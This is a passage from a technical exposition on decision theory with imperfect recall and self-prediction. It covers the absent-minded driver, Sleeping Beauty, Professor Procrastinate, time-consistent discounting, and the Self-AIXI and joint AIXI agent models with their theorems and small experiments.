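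Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved in general, with help from Aumann and Roger Myerson, that every plan that is best in advance passes this test. But some plans that pass are not best in advance. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button twice and forgets the first press in between. Two rights yield 2, two lefts yield 1, and one of each yields nothing. Always pressing left passes the test, because switching a single press to right would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0.

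Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) reformulates the problem so that no agent decides twice on one trip. Two agents share the driver's goals, and neither knows which of them will act first. If both must behave alike, their only equilibrium is the driver's best plan. Without that requirement, there is another equilibrium in which one always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve, so the two problems are not quite the same.

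### Is the present act really alone?

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that at $p=2/3$ the driver is indifferent between all his options. He then has no reason to use the two-thirds coin, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he uses it at the other junction. Without a coin, neither act passes the test, because a driver who is sure he will do one would rather do the other. If leaving at the first junction pays 1, the method does have a solution, although Schwarz says it has none. At $p=1/2$ both acts are worth 2, and this is again the best plan.

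Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply to the charge that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control a later act. They ask in return what psychic process convinces him that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

They also propose a test in which the driver does control the later act. Suppose a program in the car carries out the two-thirds plan. At each junction, the driver may press a button that replaces it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that continues with probability $1/3$. If he expects never to press the button, pressing it is worth 1.8 and not pressing it 1.6, so the best plan seems to fail, but the button gives him an option he didn't have before. A driver who knew about it in the bar would plan to press it a quarter of the time, which raises the value of the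 trip from 1.333 to 1.375. At a junction, pressing and not pressing are then equally good, as the general result requires.

### Two rules for where one is

The probability $1/(1+p)$ of being at the first junction comes from counting junctions over many trips. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a second rule, which keeps the probability of each whole trip and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. The first junction then has probability $(1-p)+p/2=1-p/2$, which is $2/3$ under the best plan instead of 0.6.

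Philosophers call the two rules *thirding* and *halving*, after two answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets the first waking before the second. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake.

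One argument against halving uses bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a road has one junction or two, and the driver always continues. A halfer who reaches a junction gives the short road a probability of 1/2, so he will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. But on the long road he accepts it twice, so over both roads he loses an average of $0.45 per trip. The argument assumes that he considers only the bet in front of him. If he treats accepting it as evidence that he also accepts at the other junction, he counts a $2 loss on the long road and refuses the bet.

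Thirding gives suitable odds for separate bets, but these can differ from the odds at the start. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger*, a car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. At each junction the car reaches, a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. A ticket is worth only $25 at the start but $50 at the second junction, so someone who buys at every junction makes $5 per trip on average.

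The same double counting explains why the driver expects 1.6 on the road from a plan worth $4/3$ in the bar. In 900 trips under the best plan, he reaches a junction 1,500 times, and 600 of those are at the second junction. The average payoff is $4/3$ per trip. The average per junction is 1.6 because it counts the 600 trips that pass the first junction twice, and all the positive payoffs come from those trips. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, note that once on the road, the driver would refuse an offer of $4/3$ to quit, though he thought it fair in the bar.

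### What each treatment conditions on

When the driver plans in the bar, he evaluates a policy and needs no belief about his position. SPEDT also conditions on a policy, but its agent knows where it is in the sequence. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver follows causal decision theory. He intervenes only on his present act and holds fixed the other act and his beliefs about his position. In Piccione and Rubinstein's first calculation, the driver intervenes on his present act and any later one, but keeps the odds about his position that came from the old plan.

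An evidential driver treats his choice as evidence about the act at both junctions. Schwarz works out what this implies. Choosing $p$ now means that he also chooses $p$ at the other junction, and his odds on where he is change accordingly. With thirding, he expects

$$\frac{4p-3p^2}{1+p}+\frac{p\,(4-3p)}{1+p}=\frac{2\,(4p-3p^2)}{1+p},$$

which is highest at about $p=0.53$. The denominator is the average number of junctions per trip, so this driver gives up some value per trip in order to pass fewer junctions. With halving, each destination keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the driver chooses $2/3$ again.

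| What the choice changes | Rule for position | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, in advance | none needed | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The present act alone | thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The present act alone | halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| This act and any later one, old odds kept | thirding | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| The act at both junctions, as evidence | thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
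| The act at both junctions, as evidence | halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Schwarz concludes that the driver should be a halfer, but the table supports this only for an evidential driver. A causal driver does better as a thirder. So we can't tell from the driver's behaviour which belief rule is right without first choosing a decision theory.

The driver could also ignore his position. Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why he shouldn't work out the best plan again at each junction and follow it. *Updateless* decision theory recommends this, and it gives $2/3$ without any dispute over beliefs. Dai admits that the approach is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it leaves out the probability of being at the first junction. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's limited memory links the two decisions, not an outside predictor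 as in Newcomb's problem.

### When causal choice recovers the best plan

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the agent may itself be the simulation, much as the driver may be at either junction. Cooper and colleagues calculate what a causal agent should do if it thinks both equally likely. In the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and in reality it costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

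$$0.5\times1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times1{,}000=499{,}500.$$

The same model can fit a less accurate predictor. A predictor that is right 75% of the time could simulate the agent half the time and fill the box at random otherwise. The agent then has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation under thirding and a 1/4 chance under halving, and a causal agent takes one box in either case.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. In their model, parts of the environment, such as predictors or similar agents, respond to the agent's policy, and a *dependence function* describes each response. They prove that if every dependence function is differentiable (no jumps or kinks), there are beliefs about the agent's position under which the best advance plan passes the causal test. If the function is a suitable polynomial, these beliefs are ordinary thirding over a fixed number of simulations. Otherwise,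 the agent gives more weight to parts of the environment that respond more strongly to its policy, and treats its act as shifting their behaviour. As with the driver, the causal gain from an act is proportional to the slope of the plan's value.

Bad plans can also pass this test. In one example, a prisoner's sister imitates her imperfectly, and the prisoner's plans to cooperate with probability 0, 0.36 and 0.88 all pass. The 0.88 plan is the best possible, but the 0.36 plan is the worst. It passes because the slope of the expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

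Their main negative result is for functions that jump. They prove that in some problems with such functions, no beliefs that meet two requirements make the best plan pass. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise under its plan.

For example, suppose taking A pays 1 and taking B pays 0. Two detectors each raise an alarm unless the agent's policy is to take B with certainty, and the agent loses 10 if both alarms go off. The best plan is always to take B. But under that plan neither alarm goes off, and setting off only one would not cause the loss. An agent that thinks it might be a detector therefore expects to lose nothing by taking A if it is a detector, and to gain 1 if it is the real agent. So it prefers A, whatever credence it gives to each position.

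The positive results also assume that the agent and the things that depend on it randomize independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. The required beliefs may also be hard to accept. An agent may reasonably suspect that it is a simulation, but it would find it harder to believe that it might be a DNA test.

The best plan may be hard to find even when it passes the causal test. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that best advance plans are hard to compute or even approximate, and studies plans that pass such tests as a more tractable goal. In some settings the two kinds of plan coincide. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves that the equilibria in its model are the same whether a forgetful respondent plans in advance or chooses on the spot, so one can find them without specifying what the respondent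 believes about the date.

### Why perfect memory removes the problem

An agent with perfect memory knows its own past acts at every decision and never faces the same decision twice in one trip. Changing its act at one decision therefore can't change its chance of reaching that decision. If an act looks better when the agent gets there, it would also have made the plan better in advance. The same is true of AIXI, which keeps its whole history.

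For the driver, the same $p$ determines both his chance of reaching the second junction and what he does there. Because a single trip can include both junctions, his probabilities of reaching them add up to $1+p$. He has to rescale these before he can use them as beliefs about where he is, a step that an agent that remembers its acts never needs.

Forgetting can cause trouble even if the agent never faces the same decision twice. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and can stop for 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the toss and must choose left or right. After heads, left pays 3 and right pays 0; after tails, left pays 0 and right pays 4. The best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on and choose right after tails, for an average of 3. On seeing heads, the agent would rather go on and choose left, but when it has to choose, it will have forgotten why it preferred left. Piccione and Rubinstein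 compare such cases to an officer in the field who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send an order to fire. If the agent could leave itself a one-word note, "left" or "right", it would go on every time and average 3.5.

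## Self-AIXI predicts later choices instead of planning them

An agent with a perfect memory can still fail to carry out its plan. If it suspects it will fail, it can choose its current action to suit either the plan or what it will probably do instead. Moral philosophers and economists studied this choice before Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own later actions.

### Professor Procrastinate

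A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper she will soon present as a job talk. If he agrees and reviews it, she will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If he agrees and never reviews it, she will get no offer. He can review the paper, but if he agreed, he wouldn't get round to it. The three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.

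The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Goldman in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986. According to *possibilism*, people ought to do whatever is part of the best series of acts they can perform. Procrastinate can agree and then review the paper, so he ought to agree. According to *actualism*, he ought to compare what would actually happen after each act he can perform now. Declining would lead to 0.5 and agreeing to 0, so he ought to decline.

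If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice about his first step and then behaves as usual, the student gets the worst outcome. The actualist's advice avoids this, but it lets him use his laziness as an excuse.

Actualism also seems to contradict itself. Procrastinate can agree and review the paper, which has the best result, so he apparently ought to do that and also ought to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't do the work. If he agreed and did it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. Declining is the better of two present acts, but only the second best of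 three complete plans.

The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* instead assumes that the future is open and looks for a third answer. If an agent has only a probability $p$ of doing the review, agreeing has an expected utility of $p$ and declining has 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility should agree if $p$ is above 0.5.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

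Economists encountered the same problem with agents whose preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. He would most like to hear them sing and then sail home. But he knows that once he hears them, he will want to stay forever, which he now regards as the worst outcome. He could also have his crew tie him to the mast, which would get him home with some humiliation.

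| Approach | What the agent treats as its choice now | How it treats its later acts | What Ulysses does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | a whole plan | assumes they will follow the plan | sails free and stays on the island |
| Sophisticated | the present act | predicts them from its later preferences | has himself tied to the mast |
| Resolute | a whole plan | carries them out because it planned them | sails free and goes home |

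The economist Robert Strotz described naive and sophisticated planners in 1955, and Peter Hammond later developed the contrast for decision trees. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. Sophisticated choice assumes *separability*, which means that the rational choice at a later point depends only on what can still happen from there. *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz, 2020) drops this assumption and proposes wise choice, a policy between sophisticated and resolute choice.

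*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an example of an agent that can either take a reward of 4 now and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 now and choose again at the second step. The second choice is between a reward of 3 at that step and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at the third step. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. Taking 4 now is then worth 8, taking 1 and then 3 is worth $2+3=5$, and taking 1, then 1, then 3 is worth $2+1+6=9$. But at the second step, the agent will weight that step by 3 and the third by 1. It will then value taking 3 immediately at 9, and taking 1 followed by 3 at $3+3=6$.

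A naive agent aims for a value of 9, measured by its first set of weights, but gets 5. A sophisticated agent foresees that its weights will change and takes the immediate reward, worth 8 by the same measure. A resolute agent gets 9 if it can keep to its plan despite its later preferences.

### Discounting and changes of plan

An agent *discounts* rewards if it gives less weight to later ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But thirty days later, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

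*Hyperbolic* discounting can produce this reversal. It gives a reward $n$ days away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$. With $\kappa=0.2$, a month in advance the $100 is worth $100/7\approx14.3$ and the $110 is worth $110/7.2\approx15.3$, so the agent plans to wait. On the day the $100 is available, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only $110/1.2\approx91.7$. The agent's preference switches when the smaller reward is five days away. *Time Discounting and Time Consistency* connects this kind of discounting with procrastination and addiction.

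*Geometric* discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. The agent then compares 100 with $110\gamma$ whether the rewards are a month away or a day away, so it never switches.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a general result. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Its plans are time consistent in every environment if and only if for each $k$ there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

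$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but the ratio between any two of them must stay the same. Such scaling multiplies every plan's value by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. If a ratio changes, one can always build a choice that the agent will reverse. In the hyperbolic example, the later day's weight is 0.97 of the earlier day's when both are a month away, and 0.83 when the earlier day arrives. The ratio of the two rewards, $100/110\approx0.91$, lies between these numbers, so the agent reverses its choice.

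If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that satisfies the condition, as Strotz had found. Lattimore and Hutter's version also allows weights that depend on the date. A fixed lifetime then satisfies the condition, and so does giving step $t$ the weight $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, which makes an agent more farsighted as it ages.

Small violations of time consistency do little harm. For example, an agent with geometric weights and $\gamma=0.9$ might look only 100 steps ahead to save computation. If no reward exceeds 1, Lattimore and Hutter's bound implies that the agent's changes of plan lower its total reward, weighted by its initial weights, by less than 0.0003.

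For large violations they recommend the sophisticated approach, which treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. The players look for a policy that none of them would gain by abandoning alone. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), a study of agents who decide how much to consume over time, uses the same approach and calls the result second-best.

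Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists, but there may be several. The agent that always looked two steps ahead and never collected its growing prize was naive. A sophisticated agent waits if it expects to collect at the second step, and collects at once if it expects to wait at the second step. Both expectations are consistent, so foresight alone doesn't determine what the agent does.

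### Two mixtures and one maximization

Self-AIXI discounts geometrically, so its preferences don't shift with time. It is instead uncertain about its later actions because it never works out what they will be. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* as a theoretical model of programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search picks. The network then guides the next search, so each program is partly predicting its own improvements. Catt and colleagues wanted to know how well an agent could perform if prediction replaced planning entirely.

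Self-AIXI has the same environment mixture $\xi$ as AIXI, with weights that change only when a percept arrives. It also has a mixture $\zeta$ over *policies*, which serves as its self-model:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}.$$

A policy gains weight whenever it gave the agent's latest action a higher probability than the average policy did. The agent then values an action by assuming that the self-model will supply all the later ones:

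$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\Big[r(e)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q(hae,a')\Big].$$

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q(h,a)$. Its formula differs from AIXI's only in taking an average over $a'$ instead of a maximum. Self-AIXI therefore maximizes only over its present action, while AIXI also maximizes at every future step.

An average is also easier to estimate than a maximum. The agent can simulate some futures with its two models and average the results, without comparing every action at every later step.

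Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence about itself but not about the world. If it pets a kitten, it expects to pet more kittens, but it doesn't change its weights on environments until the next percept. So it doesn't take the petting as a sign of infection.

In the formula above, the action that the agent is still considering counts as evidence about its later ones, because $\zeta(a'\mid hae)$ uses the policy weights as they would be after $a$. One equation in the paper by Catt and colleagues uses the weights from before $a$ instead. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, treat this as a slip, since it would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist rather than an evidential one.

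The difference can change the agent's choice in a case like Procrastinate's. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.4 to being conscientious, meaning it agrees to 80% of requests and always does the work, and weight 0.6 to being careless, meaning it agrees to 20% and never does the work. If it keeps these weights, agreeing is worth 0.4, so it declines. If it counts agreeing as evidence, the weight on "conscientious" rises to $0.32/0.44\approx0.73$, and it agrees.

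To make this update, the agent divides by $\zeta(a\mid h)$, the probability it assigns to the action it is deciding on. Levi thought a deliberating agent should not assign such probabilities. As in the examples of the imitator and the boxes, the update is also only as accurate as the action probabilities it uses, which here are the rates of 80% and 20%.

### How prediction can catch up with planning

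Self-AIXI loses some reward at first, as the three-lever machine shows. Either A or B pays 1, and C always pays 0.6. With two pulls, AIXI explores by pulling A or B first and expects a total of 1.5, compared with 1.2 from pulling C twice.

Self-AIXI has to ask whether it will use what it learns. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to picking the best lever on the second pull, and suppose it expects otherwise to pick one of the other two at random. After starting with A, the best lever pays 1 and the others 0.3 on average. After starting with C, the best lever is C again, and A and B are worth 0.5 each. The two openings are worth

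$$\text{A: }0.5+q+0.3(1-q)=0.8+0.7q,\qquad\text{C: }0.6+0.6q+0.5(1-q)=1.1+0.1q.$$

So the agent explores only if $q$ is above one half. If it thinks it will pull levers at random, $q$ is 1/3, so it starts with C.

The agent now plays this game repeatedly, with a new machine each time. It starts with weight 0.05 on the hypothesis that it always picks the best lever on its second pull, and 0.95 on the hypothesis that it picks at random. This makes $q$ about 0.37, so the agent opens with C. On the second pull, it has no later action to predict, so it takes the best lever, which is C again. The first hypothesis gave that choice three times the probability that the second did, so its weight rises to 0.14, and to 0.32 after another round. This raises $q$ to 0.55, so in the third round the agent opens with A or B, as AIXI would.

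The same can happen over more steps. Once the self-model predicts the last choice correctly, maximizing at the step before it amounts to planning two steps ahead. Once it also predicts the second-to-last choice correctly, maximizing one step earlier is in effect planning three steps ahead. If the self-model predicted perfectly in every possible history, each action would be the best one given that the agent then continued with its own policy, and a policy with this property in every possible history is optimal.

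However, this depended on a convenient hypothesis. The agent had seen itself choose well only after opening with C, but it concluded that it would also choose well after opening with A. If its self-model had learned about each situation separately, $q$ would have stayed at about 0.37 after an A opening, and the agent would have kept pulling C.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's:

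$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\xi(h)-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big]\to0\quad\text{as the history grows.}$$

Here $V^*_\xi$ is the value of planning optimally from history $h$, as AIXI would, and $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ is the value of continuing as Self-AIXI. The expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces in the true environment. Both values are computed from the agent's environment mixture, so Self-AIXI does about as well as AIXI would from the same point with the same beliefs, but it may already have missed things that AIXI would have explored.

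The theorem assumes, as AIXI does, that the true environment is among those the agent considers. It also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight among the policies in its self-model, which is a second grain-of-truth condition. The self-model then learns to predict the agent's actions along the histories that occur, for the same reason that an environment mixture learns to predict percepts.

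This second condition is hard to meet for the same reason that AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses. Catt and colleagues only assume that a suitable class exists, but Wyeth and colleagues construct one with reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that let programs predict programs like themselves.

The remaining assumption concerns histories that don't occur. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the *shortfall* at $h$, the value of the best plan from there minus the value of acting as the self-model predicts. If choosing the best present action never gained more than $\beta$ over the self-model's prediction, the shortfall could never exceed $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.1. But the self-model becomes accurate only on the path that the agent takes, and the best plan may leave that path. Catt and colleagues therefore require the policy to be *sensible off-policy*, which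 means that from some time on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma.$$

On the left is the expected shortfall after whichever action makes it largest, and on the right is the shortfall after the action that the agent takes. The agent must expect to act almost as well in situations it avoids as in those it enters. With $\alpha=0.05$, the bound of 0.1 grows to about 0.18. (Catt and colleagues state the condition for the agent's actual policy, but their proof applies it to the self-model's predictions, as here.)

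They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Two further theorems extend the result to rewards in the true environment, and each adds an assumption. One assumes that the environment mixture learns to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy, although the agent has been following its own.

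### Five small environments

Catt and colleagues also ran experiments, starting from Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI. That approximation replaces the universal mixture with *context tree weighting*, a fast way of averaging over many models that predict the next symbol from the last few. It replaces exhaustive planning with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. In the original agent, the simulated futures continue with random actions. The self-predicting version instead predicted the agent's actions in those futures, using a second context-tree model trained on its past actions.

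Each agent played each environment once, for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step. These are their average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-predicting agent did better in the first three environments, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which were easier. The original agent can also reach optimal play in all five, given more data and computation, so the self-predicting agent's advantage is speed.

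The experiment used one run per environment, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Both agents searched many steps ahead, so the experiment tested whether a self-model makes a good guide for planning, not whether an agent can do without planning. Both agents also took random actions, with a probability that started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.1% per step. These random actions, about 200 per run, put the agents in some situations they would not have chosen to enter.

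### Sink or swim

Without such accidents, an agent that predicts its later choices can get stuck. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an agent on an island that wants to reach another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0.

AIXI jumps because it assumes that it will take the best action in the water, which makes jumping worth 1. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives swimming a probability of $p$, jumping is worth $p$, and the agent jumps only if $p$ is above 0.5. At $p = 0.4$, it stays on the island. If it fell in, however, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0.

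The agent can't discover this by staying on the island. Each day there adds to the evidence that it is the kind of agent that stays, but that evidence may have no bearing on what it would do in the water. If it faced such a crossing every day, it could lose half a point a day forever while predicting its own behaviour perfectly. Falling into the water once by accident could be enough to correct the error.

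The numbers are the same as for Professor Procrastinate, but the swimmer is wrong to be pessimistic about their own later choice, whereas the professor was right. A sophisticated chooser would get both cases right because it predicts its later acts by working out what it will prefer, and the swimmer will prefer to swim. Self-AIXI relies on its record instead, and it has no record here. An agent that maximized over its next two actions together would also jump. Such *k-step planners* come up again in the twins example.

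The example violates the off-policy condition. For a single crossing, the shortfall is $1-0.4=0.6$ in the water and 0 after staying, when there is nothing left to lose. No value of $\alpha$ makes 0.6 less than or equal to $(1+\alpha)\times0$. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it requires the agent to know that it would swim before it has ever been in the water.

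AIXI can also miss rewards by not exploring, for example when it never learns which lever gives a reward. But Self-AIXI holds back to avoid a bad choice of its own that it would never actually make.

### When the agent isn't in control

The same caution helps an agent that actually fails to carry out its plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 1, staying outside 0.5 and misbehaving 0, and that in an irradiated room the robot does what it intended only 30% of the time.

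AIXI cannot learn to expect its own misbehavior if its history records the actions it actually carried out. It sees that bad actions led to bad results, so it plans to take good ones next time. It values entering at 1, gets 0.3 on average, and enters again. In a footnote, Wyeth applies Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction" to AIXI. Self-AIXI updates its self-model on the same record, learns that it will probably misbehave, and stays outside.

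| Case | Chance that the agent does what is best | AIXI's average | Self-AIXI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, with a self-model below 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Irradiated room, after learning | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed another repair, which Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*. At every step, this agent recomputes which actions it had intended in the past. It then treats any difference between intention and result as a feature of the environment, which AIXI can learn about in the usual way.

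If something always swaps two of the agent's actions, hardened AIXI learns to choose one in order to get the other. Self-AIXI can't do this, because it maximizes over its present action and so assumes that at least this action will be carried out. Wyeth finds that assumption acceptable, because a decision theory is supposed to tell an agent what to do when it is in control.

A designer might hope to get both benefits by starting the agent with a lot of trust in itself. Suppose the robot gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that it does what is best 95% of the time, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it does so 30% of the time. It expects to succeed with probability 0.885, so it enters the room. The swimmer would jump if given the same self-model. After one failure, the robot's estimate falls to 0.55 and it tries again. After a second failure, the estimate falls to 0.33 and it stays out. Wyeth tried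 to prove that enough initial self-trust makes an agent of this general type nearly optimal, but has since marked the proof as broken.

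## Joint AIXI uses one model for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps separate mixtures for its actions and its percepts. A more direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to give it a single mixture that predicts the whole history symbol by symbol, treating actions and percepts alike. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. They say researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design would fail.

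### One set of weights

Joint AIXI's hypotheses are all the distributions over sequences of alternating actions and percepts that a program can approximate from below. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ has a prior weight $w_\lambda$, as in Solomonoff's original predictor, and $\rho$ is their mixture. When the agent considers action $a$ after history $h$, it updates the weights on $a$ before it predicts the next percept:

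$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=\frac{w_\lambda\,\lambda(ha)}{\rho(ha)}.$$

The factor $\lambda(ha)$ is the joint probability of all actions and percepts so far, including the action under consideration. The corresponding factor in AIXI's weights contains only percept probabilities. Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, taking the best action at every later step. It is therefore a form of SAEDT with a universal prior.

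In the parasite problem, suppose an agent gives weight 0.5 to each of two joint hypotheses. In one, it is infected and pets kittens with probability 0.8, and in the other, it is healthy and pets them with probability 0.2. Petting a kitten raises the weight on infection to 0.8. If the agent instead gives weight 0.25 to each of the four combinations of infection status and petting rate, petting a kitten still raises the probability of the higher rate to 0.8, but the probability of infection stays at 0.5 because the two rates are equally common among infected and healthy agents.

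Like the prior with four combinations, Self-AIXI's prior multiplies a weight for the policy by a weight for the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with universal weights, such a prior gives AIXI's own percept mixture, up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI's prior also includes hypotheses that link the agent's actions to hidden facts, which make its actions evidence about the world.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that mixes the joint hypotheses' percept predictions and updates their weights only on percepts. A single hypothesis may still make petting evidence of infection and predict illness after it with probability 0.8. But suppose the agent decides by calculation and is ill after half of many separate encounters with kittens. This hypothesis then loses an average of 0.32 bits per encounter to one that predicts illness with probability 0.5, which over ten encounters shifts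 the odds against it by a factor of about nine. Wyeth and Hutter say this mixture seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, but evaluates them by causal standards.

### An environment that copies the action

The simplest test has two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward equal to the action. AIXI learns this rule quickly. One of its hypotheses, with some weight $w$, is that the reward copies the action, and this hypothesis gives the correct rewards probability 1 whatever the agent does. AIXI's mixture therefore gives the whole sequence of rewards a probability of at least $w$. If $w=2^{-10}$, AIXI can give the correct reward a probability of one half or less at most ten times.

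Joint AIXI can't use the copying rule alone as a hypothesis, because each hypothesis must also give probabilities for the actions. It could combine the rule with fair coin tosses for the actions, but that hypothesis gives a history of $t$ steps a probability of $2^{-t}$. If another hypothesis gives each action probability 0.8 and each correct reward probability 0.9, its weight relative to the first grows by a factor of $0.72/0.5=1.44$ per step, even though it predicts rewards less well.

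The best combination would pair the rival's action predictions with the exact copying rule. This is possible if the rival's predictions are computable, but not always if they aren't. The probability of the next action is a ratio of two history probabilities. A program that approximates both probabilities from below may be unable to approximate the ratio from below, because every increase in the denominator lowers the ratio. So the class of hypotheses can contain a good predictor of the whole history without containing the version that adds the copying rule.

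Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that this can prevent learning. For some action sequences, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards at each step tends to zero. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose each free symbol. At infinitely many steps, the predictor gives the correct copy a probability that stays clearly below 1, even though the rule has never failed.

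No computable action sequence has this effect, because the whole history is then computable too and some hypothesis predicts it perfectly. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing over its entire mixture, and in general no program among its hypotheses can reproduce that calculation. Its history therefore comes from a process outside its hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about such actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

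### What normalisation repairs

Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, like AIXI's, can add up to less than one. *Normalisation* rescales them at each step so that they add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the agent takes.

Normalisation doesn't alter the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong reward, so the two theorems together imply that even the original mixture doesn't keep assigning a high probability to the wrong reward in the copying environment. For example, it might give 0.6 to the right reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, with 0.399 missing. Rescaling turns the 0.6 into $0.6/0.601\approx0.998$. If missing probability means death, as it can for AIXI, the original agent knows what its next reward will be if it survives, but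 keeps assigning a substantial probability to dying.

The repair gives a weaker guarantee than AIXI's, because it doesn't limit how many errors the agent makes before it converges. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the repair extends to environments with random percepts, but they think it unlikely. Normalising also prevents the agent from using missing probability to represent a risk of dying.

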